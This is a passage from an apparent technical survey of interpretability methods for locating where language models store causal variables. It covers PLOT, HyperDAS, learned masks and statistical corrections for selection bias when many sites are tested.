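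Patching one site at a time can also miss a variable with copies at several positions, or a pointer that has to match an address elsewhere. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, swapping a single attention head's output in a run with corrupted input had almost no effect unless the researchers also restored the residual stream from the layer below.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for such cases. They patched each cell alone and together with one other region of the same layer, then used whichever gave the cell the larger effect. Where the second region helped, the median gain was only 0.2% of the effect of replacing the whole input. This is good evidence that patching cells one at a time misses little on tasks like theirs, many of which concern grammar. The evidence is weaker for tasks that depend on matching pointers, such as the belief stories of Prakash and colleagues.

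DAS found a direction that changed the output at 4,300 of the roughly 4,600 cells where full-vector patching found no significant effect. A screen based on full-vector patching would skip all of these cells. Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that a learned effect at such a cell isn't evidence that the network uses the site. Most of the effects were also small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

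### PLOT: matching sites to variables by their effects

PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport) turns coarse-to-fine search into a fixed procedure. It compares how the output changes when a variable changes in the causal model with how it changes when the experimenter swaps the activations at a site in the network. If the two effects are similar over many input pairs, the site is a good candidate for the variable's location.

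**Effect signatures.** For each variable and pair, PLOT records the causal model's output after the exchange minus its output before. In the salmon pair where both the order and the letters differ, exchanging the position turns D into C. The recorded difference has one entry per letter of the alphabet, with −1 for D, +1 for C and 0 elsewhere. Exchanging the answer letter gives −1 for D and +1 for F. For each site, PLOT exchanges the whole site in the network and records how the scores for the 26 letters change. It averages these changes within each of the three kinds of pair and rescales them. Each variable and each site has a signature of 3 × 26 = 78 numbers.

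**Matching.** Optimal transport is a way of moving one set of weights onto another at the lowest total cost. The variables start with equal shares of a total weight of 1, and PLOT distributes this weight over the sites. If u_i is the signature of variable i and v_j that of site j, it chooses weights Π_ij that minimise

Σ Π_ij ‖u_i − v_j‖² + ε × (a penalty for concentrating the weight)

A large Π_ij means that site j affects the output in a similar way to variable i. The penalty, with strength ε, makes the problem quick to solve.

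To choose a site for each variable in the language-model experiment, PLOT takes the six layers with the most weight for that variable. It then exchanges the whole vector at each of these layers on a separate set of calibration pairs and keeps the layer with the highest IIA.

PLOT then divides the chosen layer's vector into smaller parts, either blocks of neurons or groups of principal components (the main directions of variation), and repeats the matching. Alternatively, it runs DAS at the chosen layer, a version Chang and colleagues call PLOT-DAS.

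**Calibration and testing.** Without DAS, PLOT combines several small parts into one intervention:

h ← h_base + λ Σ w_j W_j W_jᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The columns of W_j are the directions in part j. The weights w_j come from the matching and add up to 1. The calibration pairs determine the number of parts to use and the strength λ. A third set of pairs provides the final score, so interventions aren't scored on the pairs used to choose them.

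The strength λ makes this intervention different from an ordinary interchange. With five equally weighted parts, λ = 5 moves each part exactly to its source value. The search in Gemma allowed strengths up to 30, which can push the state far beyond its values in the source run. High IIA at such a strength would be weaker evidence about how the network normally works. PLOT-DAS avoids this problem because DAS performs an ordinary interchange.

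### How ordinary optimal transport chose the wrong layer

Standard optimal transport fixes how much weight each variable sends and each layer receives. With two variables and 26 layers, each variable sends half the total weight and each layer receives 1/26. A layer that matches a variable well therefore receives the same weight as a layer that does nothing.

In all five runs, this version chose layer 6 for the position of the correct option, and IIA there was 0.000. PLOT had tested the six layers with the most weight and kept the best, so all six must have scored 0.000.

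Chang and colleagues therefore use unbalanced optimal transport, which lets a layer receive more or less than its equal share but penalizes the difference. This method selected layer 17 in three runs and layer 19 in two, with IIA between 0.685 and 0.775. For the answer letter, both versions selected layer 24, with IIA of at least 0.965.

Layers 17 and 19 also show when a whole-vector screen can find the position variable. At the last token of Gemma-2 2B, a few layers seem to contain the position before the letter replaces it, so exchanging the whole vector there moves mostly the position. The screen would have had much more trouble if the position and letter had always appeared together.

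### Binary addition and multiple choice

Chang and colleagues tested the method on a small recurrent network that adds two four-bit binary numbers. It reads one pair of digits at each of four time steps, starting with the least significant, and keeps a state of 16 numbers between steps. The variables are the three internal carries. They also tested the method on a language model, Gemma-2 2B, using the colour questions, again at the last token only.

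| Task | Search | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | DAS at all four time steps | 0.991 | 54.7 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT-DAS | 0.991 | 15.2 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT with principal components | 0.936 | 20.4 seconds |
| Multiple choice | DAS at all 26 layers | 0.896 | 510 minutes |
| Multiple choice | PLOT-DAS | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| Multiple choice | PLOT with principal components | 0.861 | 68 minutes |

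Most of the saving comes from doing fewer training runs. For addition, the full search trains 60 subspaces (3 carries × 4 time steps × 5 values of k), while PLOT-DAS trains 15. For multiple choice, the full search trains 520 and PLOT-DAS trains 20. At 59 seconds each, those 20 runs take just under 20 minutes, which leaves about 6 minutes for finding the layers.

PLOT without DAS needs no gradients, but it is slower than PLOT-DAS on both tasks. In Gemma, its last stage tries up to 1,120 combinations of settings for each variable. PLOT did worse without the coarse stage. Matching groups of principal components from all the layers at once took 125 minutes and reached 0.838. With blocks of neurons instead, the average fell to 0.596, and results varied widely between runs.

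The averages for multiple choice combine two variables with different results. PLOT-DAS nearly matched the full search for the answer letter (0.869 against 0.870) but scored lower for the position of the correct option (0.881 against 0.922). Position is the better test of the search, because the letter is easy to locate at the last token. Exchanging the whole vector at layer 24 scored well above either version of DAS for the letter, though on the calibration pairs instead of the test pairs. The coarse search may have lost some accuracy for position, but with five runs and standard deviations of 0.054 and 0.028, the difference could also be chance.

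### How much of the saving comes from PLOT

The twentyfold speed-up is relative to a search that tries ten values of k at every layer. A researcher could instead sweep the layers with one value of k and try the other nine only at each variable's best layer. This would take 52 + 18 = 70 runs, or about 69 minutes at the same rate. PLOT-DAS would still be faster, but less than three times as fast.

Chang and colleagues also tested a method that learns which principal components to exchange. It took 15 minutes and reached an average IIA of 0.857, slightly below PLOT-DAS's.

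Optimal transport itself seems to matter less than the two-stage search. The researchers replaced it with simpler ways of weighting sites, using the version that refines the chosen layer into blocks of neurons:

| Weighting method | IIA | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced optimal transport, standard signatures | 0.833 | 49 minutes |
| Unbalanced optimal transport, size of the output change only | 0.862 | 41 minutes |
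| Similarity of standard signatures (cosine) | 0.800 | 16 minutes |
| IIA of each site | 0.853 | 24 minutes |

The second row uses a signature that records how much the output distribution changes on each pair, but not which letter gains. It did at least as well as the standard signature. Weighting the sites by their own IIA was nearly as accurate as the standard version and took about half as long. A plain full-vector screen would probably give PLOT-DAS most of its saving too, although the researchers didn't test that combination.

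### Layers were searched, token positions were not

The language-model experiment supports PLOT as a way to choose among layers at the last token. The evidence that it can choose among positions comes from time steps in the recurrent network, where the problem is much easier. Unlike a transformer, that network can pass information forward only through its state. Exchanging the state after a carry has been computed therefore replaces everything the network has kept from earlier digits, leaving no second copy elsewhere.

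Searching only the last token also leaves out the letter of the correct option. Muratore and Mathis, like Mueller and colleagues, found that letter to be the better site in earlier layers. PLOT's search of Gemma could therefore find where the position variable reaches the last token, but not where it first has an effect.

If 26 sites take about 6 minutes, extending the coarse stage to ten positions, or 260 sites, would take about an hour. The 20 DAS runs would add another 20 minutes, while the corresponding full sweep would take 85 hours. These times are extrapolated, and the matching would have to handle many more irrelevant sites. The coarse stage could still miss a variable that responds only when two positions change together, because it exchanges each site separately.

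## Learning which positions to intervene on

PLOT reduces the number of DAS runs by ranking sites first. HyperDAS instead trains one network to predict, for each pair of prompts, which tokens to exchange and along which directions. Sun and colleagues call this network a hypernetwork, meaning that its output sets the parameters of an operation in another network. Here, the operation is an interchange intervention at one layer of the language model under study, whose weights stay frozen. The researcher still has to choose the layer.

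### A score for every pair of tokens

The hypernetwork takes as input a description of the concept, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on the base and source prompts. It is a transformer with eight blocks, each of which attends to the words of the description and to both sets of activations at every layer of the language model. The final vector, e, therefore depends on the concept and both prompts.

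HyperDAS then uses e to score every pairing of a base token with a source token. Let the base be "Vienna is in", which the model should continue with "Austria", and let the source be "I love Paris". The tokeniser splits "Vienna" into "Vie" and "nna". For each pairing, HyperDAS joins the two tokens' vectors at the chosen layer, compresses the result to the size of a single vector with a learned linear map, and compares it with e. Each base token also gets a score for no intervention, computed from its own vector alone. A softmax turns each base token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The numbers in this table are invented:

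| Base token | I | love | Paris | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vie | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| nna | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| is | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| in | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Choosing a token is a yes-or-no decision, which gradient descent can't adjust gradually. During training, HyperDAS therefore mixes vectors according to the weights. If G(b, c) is the weight for base token b and source token c, the mixture for token b is

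h_mix(b) = G(b, none) h_base(b) + Σ_c G(b, c) h_source(c)

The method then applies the usual DAS exchange at every base token, using the mixture instead of the source vector. For "nna", 85% of the mixture comes from "Paris" and 10% from the token's own vector. A no-intervention weight of 1 would leave the token unchanged, and a weight of 1 for "Paris" would make this an ordinary interchange.

A second loss term discourages HyperDAS from copying one source token into many base tokens. It adds up the weights in each source token's column and penalises every total above 1:

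sparsity loss = (1 / number of source tokens) × (sum of all column totals that exceed 1)

The "Paris" column in the table adds up to 1.25 and the other two each add up to far less than 1, so the loss is 1.25 / 3, or about 0.42. Sun and colleagues introduce this term halfway through training and gradually raise its weight from 0 to 1.5.

At test time, HyperDAS stops mixing and keeps a pairing only if its weight is the highest in both its row and its column. "Paris" has the highest weight in all four base tokens' rows, but only "nna" has the highest weight in the "Paris" column. So the intervention replaces the subspace at "nna" with the one at "Paris" and leaves the other tokens alone, and the model should then answer "France". With longer prompts, HyperDAS can keep several pairs, but no token can be in more than one.

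This one-to-one rule is also an assumption about the language model. If the model stored the country at both tokens of a two-token name, an intervention using a one-token source name could replace only one copy.

### Adapting the subspace

HyperDAS learns one shared matrix R′ and adjusts it for each concept and pair of prompts. In the main experiments, R′ has 128 orthonormal rows of 4,096 entries. A small feed-forward network turns e into a vector v, and the directions to exchange are the rows of

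R = R′ (I − 2vvᵀ / vᵀv)

The part in brackets is a Householder transformation, which reflects every vector across the plane perpendicular to v. Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so the rows stay orthonormal. In two dimensions, R′ = [1 0] and v = (1, −1) give R = [0 1], which moves the exchange from the first coordinate to the second. The hypernetwork produces only the 4,096 entries of v, rather than the 524,288 entries of a new matrix.

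The saving limits how much the subspaces can differ. A reflection doesn't move directions perpendicular to v, so the new subspace shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with the original. The subspaces for two concepts, such as country and language, therefore share at least 126 dimensions. If HyperDAS uses the same tokens for both, it can separate the two attributes only through the one or two dimensions that differ.

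### Results on RAVEL

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on the RAVEL benchmark with Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers. The disentangle score averages a cause score and an isolation score. The cause score is the percentage of interventions that change the target attribute correctly, and the isolation score is the percentage that correctly leave a different attribute unchanged. An intervention that never has any effect gets 0 for cause and about 100 for isolation, so its disentangle score is about 50.

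The baseline was multi-task DAS (MDAS), Huang and colleagues' version of DAS for this benchmark. MDAS always exchanges the last token of the entity's name. For each method, the researchers report the best layer between 10 and 15. The table gives disentangle scores, and those for each domain are calculated from the published cause and isolation scores. The main version of HyperDAS is asymmetric, so it can treat the base and source prompts differently.

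| Domain | MDAS | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Physical objects | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Verbs | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

The asymmetric version did better than the baseline in every domain, but cities and verbs account for almost four fifths of the average gain. It selected several tokens in 53% of cases. The researchers don't report leaving out the selected tokens one at a time, so some of them may be unnecessary.

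HyperDAS took 468,923 teraFLOPs for one pass through the training data for a city's country, about 2.4 times the 193,833 that MDAS took. But MDAS tests only one position per run, so sweeping three positions would take more computation than one HyperDAS run. HyperDAS also needs 52 GB of memory on top of the language model, however many attributes it covers, while MDAS needs 4.1 GB for each attribute. Training MDAS on 23 attributes at once would therefore need more memory than HyperDAS, though a researcher could train on them one at a time.

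It isn't clear how much of HyperDAS's gain comes from choosing better positions. For city names with three tokens, the symmetric version mostly chose the last token of the name in both prompts, which is where MDAS intervenes. Yet it scored 83.9 on cities, against 66.9 for MDAS. Better positions probably explain little of that difference, and a subspace that adapts to each pair of prompts is a more likely explanation. Running HyperDAS with its positions fixed at the last token of the name would test this, but the published ablations don't include it.

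The ablations on cities show that choosing positions isn't enough. Removing the learned subspace and exchanging whole vectors at the selected tokens lowered the cause score from 70.8 to 0.8 and raised the isolation score to 97.4, because the system had learned interventions that had almost no effect. Removing the hypernetwork's attention to the language model's activations did much less damage, lowering the disentangle score from 82.4 to 76.1.

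### Good scores with uninformative locations

Sun and colleagues trained versions with no sparsity loss, a moderate amount and too much. With soft mixing, all three had a disentangle score of about 94%, but they chose very different locations.

Without a sparsity loss, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source's name into most of the base tokens. In the Vienna example, this would mean high weights throughout the "Paris" column. Writing the same information in many places can change the output reliably, but it reveals little about which place normally holds it. It also stops working well when the one-to-one rule removes all but one of the copies.

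With too much sparsity loss, HyperDAS blended many vectors together. The loss allows this because it limits how much one source token contributes in total, but not how many source tokens a base token can draw on. For example, if all 16 weights in the table were 0.25, each source column would add up to 1 and the loss would be zero, even though every base token would receive an average of all the source tokens and itself. The version with too much sparsity loss failed completely under the one-to-one rule. The researchers consider such blends closer to steering a model than to interpreting it.

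The soft score therefore doesn't distinguish a useful map of locations from a useless one, so the final scores have to come from one-to-one exchanges. Even the moderate version's score may drop a lot when the exchanges become one-to-one. The researchers illustrate the three versions with a pair of prompts about occupations, and the published one-to-one score for occupations is 74.8. If the 94% also refers to occupations, the drop is about 19 points.

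HyperDAS can also learn *when* to intervene instead of *where* the concept is. Suppose the base is "Vienna, known for its Imperial palaces, is a city in the country of", the source is again "I love Paris", and the concept is latitude, so the answer should stay "Austria". If the hypernetwork has access to the word "country", it can learn to do nothing when the question and the concept differ and to swap everything when they match. It would then score well on both cause and isolation without separating latitude from country.

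The researchers observed this shortcut and blocked it by hiding the mention of the attribute and every base token after it, so that HyperDAS can't read or select them. This safeguard also hides the prompt's last token, where Mueller and colleagues found the country in later layers of Gemma-2 2B, so HyperDAS can't find the end of that path. The mask may still leave some clues, since the words before the attribute can hint at the question. Because the training and test prompts don't overlap, HyperDAS can't rely on memorised prompts, but it could rely on more general clues.

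### What it selected at layers 7, 15 and 29

HyperDAS reads all the layers but intervenes at only one, so finding the best layer still requires a sweep over layers. For cities, Sun and colleagues trained HyperDAS separately at every second layer. Both HyperDAS and MDAS scored highest around layer 15.

The researchers then looked at the pair of tokens with the largest weight at an early, a middle and a late layer. In the source prompt, HyperDAS consistently chose tokens of the city's name. Its choices in the base prompt varied much more:

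| Layer | Typical choices in the base prompt |
|---|---|
| 7 | The special token at the start of the sequence and assorted words, such as the "is" after the name |
| 15 | The city's name |
| 29 | Syntax tokens in JSON prompts, such as an opening brace, and words such as "is" |

The choice at layer 15 agrees with earlier findings about where models gather information on an entity. The choices at the other two layers are weak evidence about where the model keeps a city's attributes. The start token comes first, so its vector is the same in every prompt and can't contain information about a particular city. An opening brace that comes before the city's name can't contain that information either.

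The researchers describe the syntax tokens at layer 29 as places not previously known to store attributes. Another explanation is that HyperDAS may have selected these tokens because they could still influence the answer, whether or not they normally hold the attribute. The mask prevents HyperDAS from selecting the last token, and very few layers remain in which attention could carry a change from another position to the output.

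### Reading from one token and writing to another

If a token holds a variable, it should be the right place both to read the variable and to change it. The asymmetric version doesn't enforce this, because its linear map receives the base and source vectors in a fixed order and can treat them differently. For three-token city names, it read from the last token of the name in at least 95% of source prompts, but usually wrote to the second-to-last token in the base prompt. It therefore usually locates "country" at a different token in the same sentence depending on whether the sentence is the source or the base.

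The second-to-last token is an unlikely place for the model to store a city's country, because its vector can't depend on the last part of the name. Two cities whose names differ only in that part have identical vectors there. The successful exchange is good evidence that the model can use a country inserted at this token, since every later token can attend to it, but not that the model normally stores the country there.

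The symmetric version discourages this by randomly swapping the order in which the two vectors enter the linear map. It averaged 76.9, about 8 points below the asymmetric version and only 1 point above MDAS. The gap between the two versions is weak evidence that the model reads and writes attributes in different places, because most of it comes from verbs. Without verbs, the symmetric version averages 80.5 and the asymmetric one 81.8, and the symmetric version is slightly ahead on cities and physical objects.

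Verbs alone account for nearly 7 of the 8 points. The symmetric version changed the target attribute of a verb in 42.3% of cases, compared with 93.0% for the asymmetric version. The two attributes tested were the verb's past tense and its singular form. Models may handle these differently from facts about cities, or training may have gone badly. The paper gives one score for each setting, so repeating the runs with other seeds would help separate these explanations.

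A single symmetric HyperDAS trained on all five domains averaged only 54.8. Its cause scores ranged from 2.0 to 21.6 and its isolation scores from 94.7 to 99.3, so its interventions had almost no effect. The asymmetric version scored 80.7 in the same setting. The gap shows that the symmetric version was much harder to train on all domains together with this method. It gives almost no information about where the language model stores attributes, because the symmetric version didn't find an intervention that worked.

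### Learned masks

A simpler way to learn locations is to give each site a gate m between 0 and 1:

h(l, i) ← h_base(l, i) + m(l, i) RᵀR(h_source(l, i) − h_base(l, i))

The directions in R can differ between sites. Training adjusts the gates and directions together, and a penalty for open gates pushes gates with little effect to close. After training, the researcher rounds each gate to 0 or 1. HyperDAS does something similar within one layer, where one minus a token's no-intervention weight acts as its gate.

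A penalty for open gates favours a small set of sites, which can leave out some that hold the variable. In the earlier network with copies of a bit at tokens 2 and 3, changing either copy was enough to turn the output off. If all the training pairs go from "on" to "off", training can close the gate at one of these tokens even though both hold the bit.

*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* learns something close to this kind of mask. It assigns one number α to each layer and token position and multiplies the activation there by 1 + βα. Setting β to 1 should favour the correct answer, and setting it to −1 the wrong one. A penalty on the size of α pushes most of the numbers towards zero. The method searches layers and positions together, without sweeping over either. When it scales one activation per layer and position, it learns 912 numbers for a 19-token prompt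 in the 48-layer GPT2-XL.

However, scaling uses no source prompt, so it can strengthen or weaken what is already in a vector but can't replace Austria with France. It therefore doesn't test a causal model the way an interchange does.

The researchers also trained a separate steering vector for every site in each of five runs. The sites where training changed a vector's length most were nearly the same in every run, with a rank correlation of 0.98. For changes in direction, the correlation was only 0.35, so in this example the important locations were much more reproducible than the directions learned there.

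A mask value α tied to a token's index works only if all prompts have the same length, so a dynamic version computes α from the activation. On a task about capital cities, where a score of 0 means that the intervention always works, the dynamic version scored −0.30 on new prompts with the same template but −2.10 on a different template. The dynamic mask handles prompts of varying length, but it doesn't ensure that the intervention transfers to different wording.

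Later methods have mostly learned masks over something other than positions. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei et al., 2026) applies gates to attention heads and neurons, with a penalty that grows during training and pushes the gates to nearly 0 or 1. In GPT2-medium, this method was 229 times faster than a greedy search and found sets of components that were almost as good. The paper also found that changing two components together can have a very different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. This is a reason to learn positions jointly too, although the paper's experiments select components rather than tokens.

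Prakash and colleagues used a mask to choose directions, and *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses a mask to choose among learned features. In both cases, the researcher has to specify the site first.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains gates at every layer and token position while keeping the language model and the steering directions fixed. A penalty pulls all the gates towards the same target value. This helps set the steering strength but discourages selecting only a few positions, so the trained gates don't show where a variable is located.

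*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) avoids choosing a single layer by training DAS subspaces at several layers together, so a change in a lower layer alters the vectors that the higher interventions receive. The researcher still chooses the set of layers, and every intervention is at the subject's token.

Even closely related work hasn't kept HyperDAS's search over positions. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) describe their best design in *HyperSteer* as a simplification of HyperDAS. In this design, a hypernetwork produces one steering vector and adds it at every token position in a fixed layer. They suggest that targeting fewer positions could reduce unwanted effects. Muratore and Mathis credit HyperDAS with automating the search across positions, but in their own experiments they still choose among the benchmark's fixed tokens.

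## False findings from testing many locations

Every search described so far ends with the researcher comparing scores and keeping the best site. The score of a site chosen this way is usually too high. Measured IIA depends partly on which input pairs are in the test set, and the site with the highest score is likely to be one whose score those pairs raised. This upward error, called selection bias, can make a variable seem present when it isn't anywhere on the map, exaggerate a real effect, or lead the researcher to the wrong cell.

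### How much luck adds to the best score

A 32-layer model and a 20-token prompt give 640 sites. Suppose the true IIA (the score over an unlimited number of pairs) is 0.50 at every site, and the researcher tests each one on 200 pairs. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically falls from its true value, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 0.035. About 95% of the sites will score between 0.43 and 0.57.

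The highest score will usually be outside this range. If the 640 scores are independent, the best one is on average about 3.1 standard errors above the true value:

0.50 + 3.1 × 0.035 ≈ 0.61

Any one site has only a 0.3% chance of scoring 0.60 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 640 sites does is above 80%. About 25 sites will pass an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, which requires a score of 0.565.

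Researchers often compare several scores per site, and each extra choice adds candidates:

| What the researcher compares | Number of scores | Average best score if all are independent |
|---|---|---|
| One site, fixed in advance | 1 | 0.50 |
| 640 sites | 640 | 0.61 |
| The same sites with ten values of k and three seeds | 19,200 | 0.64 |
| All of these for four causal models | 76,800 | 0.65 |
| All of these, with pairs of positions in each layer added | 806,400 | 0.67 |

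The bias grows slowly with the number of scores but much faster as the test set shrinks. With 50 pairs instead of 200, the standard error doubles and the best score among 640 sites averages about 0.72.

In a real sweep, the scores aren't independent. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a token's vectors in layers 14 and 15 are often very similar, and exchanging either one tends to have the same result. Attention copies information between positions, so scores at different positions are related too. Researchers also normally use the same test pairs at every site, so an unusual pair raises or lowers many scores together. In the extreme case, exchanges that never change the output all get the same score, so three hundred such cells are no more likely than one to produce a high score by luck.

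This correlation makes the effective number of tests smaller than 640. If the map behaved like 32 independent sites, the best score would average 0.57. The effective number depends on the model, the task and the trained subspaces, so the size of the grid isn't enough to calculate it. The figures in the table are best read as upper estimates.

Picking the best-scoring site also affects real findings. Suppose 20 sites have a true IIA of 0.80 and the rest have 0.50. The best-scoring site will almost certainly be one of the 20, so it is correct to conclude that the variable has an effect. But that site's measured score will average about 0.85 if the sites are independent, and chance will decide which of the 20 comes first. A claim that the variable is "at layer 17" would then be much less well supported than a claim that it has an effect somewhere in the middle layers.

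### A dead salmon and a random network

Brain imaging had the same problem. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tests a very large number of small volumes of the brain. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, and some volumes in the salmon's brain appeared to respond.

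*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over the tokens, and tested every principal component in every layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Although the network had learned nothing, the resulting grid looks much like the heat map from a location search, with coloured cells wherever the correlation passed the 5% level.

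The paper points out that these weak correlations shouldn't survive a standard correction. The example shows how easily an uncorrected map can mislead, but not how often published location searches make this mistake.

### Separate pairs for training, choosing and testing

The simplest remedy is to score the chosen site again on pairs that played no part in choosing it:

1. Divide the prompts into three groups before the search begins, so that no prompt appears in more than one.
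2. Train a subspace on the first group for every site, k and seed.
3. Score all the subspaces on the second group and choose one.
4. Score that subspace once on the third group and report the result.

In the example with 640 sites, the highest-scoring site might score 0.61 in step 3, but it will average 0.50 in step 4, because scoring well by chance on one set of pairs gives it no advantage on another. The researcher can therefore search any number of sites without biasing the final score.

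This works only if the third group is independent of the other two and the researcher uses it once. If the researcher dislikes the final score, changes the grid, and tests again, the test set becomes another selection set. The procedure also corrects only the reported site's score. The other cells in the published map still show selection-set scores, and the highest of these are still likely to be too high.

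Chang and colleagues keep calibration pairs separate from test pairs for both PLOT and the full DAS search, which makes the comparison fair. For each variable, full DAS chooses the best of 260 combinations of layer and k, while PLOT-DAS chooses among only ten values of k at one layer. So full DAS would probably have gained more from luck if they had reported calibration scores.

An unbiased score doesn't make the choice of subspace reliable. In one of five runs, full DAS and PLOT-DAS both chose layer 17 for the position of the correct option, but full DAS chose k = 32 and PLOT-DAS chose k = 256. For the answer letter, full DAS chose layer 20 and PLOT-DAS chose layer 24. The test scores are valid for these subspaces, but neither result shows how many dimensions the variable occupies.

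Resampling can show how stable a choice is. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) study methods that search for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. They found that a component's causal effect varies widely from one input to the next, even when they compute it exactly. When a method picks the components with the highest average effects, small fluctuations in those averages can produce very different circuits. They recommend drawing new datasets from the original one with replacement, repeating the search on each, and reporting how much the results differ.

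A location search can use a version of this that needs no further runs of the network. The researcher already knows whether each exchange succeeded on each selection pair, so they can resample those pairs and find the best site again. If layer 17 is best in 95% of the resamples, the choice is stable. If it is best in 30% and its neighbours are best in most of the others, the paper should report a range of layers. This version accounts for chance variation in the selection pairs but not in training, because measuring the latter would require new training runs.

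### Correcting for the number of tests

When a claim must cover the whole map rather than one site, the researcher can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To hold the chance of any false finding among 640 sites to 5%, each site must pass at 0.05 / 640, or about 0.00008. With 200 pairs and a true IIA of 0.50, a site then needs 128 successes (0.64) instead of 113 (0.565), so the lucky site with 0.61 would fail.

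The correction is valid however the sites are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary when they are similar. It works only if the researcher counts everything tried. If the search included ten values of k, three seeds and four causal models, the number of tests is 76,800 and the required score rises to 0.675. Each test also needs the right baseline. For the position of the correct option, testing against zero instead of one third would make almost every site significant, with or without the correction.

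The same idea applies to confidence intervals. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far the average of a bounded score is likely to be from its true value. To estimate IIA to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, the number of pairs n must satisfy

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. A single site fixed in advance needs ln(40) / 0.005, or about 740 pairs. For all 640 intervals to hold simultaneously, δ becomes 0.05 / 640, and each site needs ln(25,600) / 0.005, or about 2,030 pairs, for a total of about 1.3 million interventions. Screening every site with 200 pairs and testing only the best one on 740 new pairs takes fewer than 129,000 interventions.

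With only 200 pairs per site, the margin is 0.10 for one site fixed in advance and 0.16 for all 640 sites together. The site that scored 0.61 would have a corrected interval from 0.45 to 0.77, which includes its true value of 0.50.

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the pairs are independent draws from the set of inputs the claim is about. A thousand pairs that reuse 50 prompts contain less information than a thousand pairs of new prompts. The researcher must also fix n in advance, because checking the score every hundred pairs and stopping when it looks good is another kind of selection.

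Asiaee mainly proposes a set of intervals that stay valid under repeated checking. One version also adapts to how much the scores vary, which can save many tests. In an experiment with simplified copies of a digit-recognition network, this version needed 64 tests to establish that one copy agreed with the original at least 90% of the time, while the Hoeffding version needed 1,141. The saving should be much smaller for a site with an IIA near 0.50, where success and failure are about equally common and the scores vary most.

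For choosing the best of many components, Asiaee suggests using the Bonferroni correction, dropping clearly inferior candidates early, or controlling the false discovery rate. Dropping candidates early would suit a location search, since most cells score low and the remaining pairs could be used to test the few contenders. The experiments cover digit recognition and circuits in GPT-2, not DAS sweeps. The mathematics applies to any score between 0 and 1, but the number of pairs it would save in a sweep is unknown.

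### Accepting a few false sites

A researcher who wants to map all the places where a variable has an effect may accept a few mistakes in return for missing fewer real sites. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the average share of false findings among the reported sites. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of K sites from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which

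i-th smallest p-value ≤ q × i / K

It then reports the first i sites. If q is 0.1 and 64 of the 640 sites have p-values below 0.01, all 64 pass, since 0.1 × 64 / 640 = 0.01. With 200 pairs, a p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a score of 0.585, well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.64. If no site had a real effect, about six would still score this high, so a list of 64 should contain only a handful of false findings.

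The procedure is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation, and most maps seem to fit that description. Its guarantee applies to the whole list, not to a selection from it. If the researcher reports only the six most surprising of the 64 sites, all six could be false.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate in a related search. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Enkhbayar searched the 512 most active features in one layer of a small model for those related to whether a film review was positive. Each feature had an artificial copy with similar correlations to the other features but no further connection to the labels. A feature counted only if it was more useful than its copy by a sufficient margin. With the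 target false discovery rate, q, set to 0.1, 129 features passed, of which at most about 13 should be false on average.

That guarantee depends on a good statistical model of the features. Enkhbayar treats them as normally distributed, which is a rough approximation for features that are often exactly zero. Enkhbayar also describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature whose real effect is weak can miss the threshold too. Likewise, in a location search, a site that fails the correction for multiple testing may still contain the variable.

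### Comparing the best score with shuffled maps

A permutation test can account for correlation between sites without estimating the effective number of tests. It asks how high the best score on the map would be if the variable's value in the source had nothing to do with the activations taken from it:

1. Run the full search and record the highest score on the map.
2. Shuffle the variable's source values among the pairs, and use the causal model to compute new predicted outputs.
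3. Repeat the full search with these outputs, including training and the choice of k and seed, and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled maps whose highest score is at least the real one) / (B + 1).

Each shuffle applies to every site at once, so neighbouring sites stay correlated as they were in the real search. Comparing the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles also accounts for the researcher having chosen the best site.

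With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (B + 1), as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes, so 20 shuffles are enough to go below 0.05. But each shuffle requires another search. Chang and colleagues' 26-layer DAS search took 510 minutes, so 20 more would take about a week on the same hardware. A faster version keeps the trained subspaces and shuffles only the outputs used for scoring. It needs no further runs of the network, but it accounts only for luck in the test pairs.

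The test assumes that the shuffled pairs are as plausible as the real ones, which is true if the researcher drew the sources at random. The assumption fails for the addition pairs in which the source always had the opposite carry from the base. Shuffling those would create pairs with matching carries, on which an exchange that does nothing would succeed, so the shuffled maps would have a different floor from the real one.

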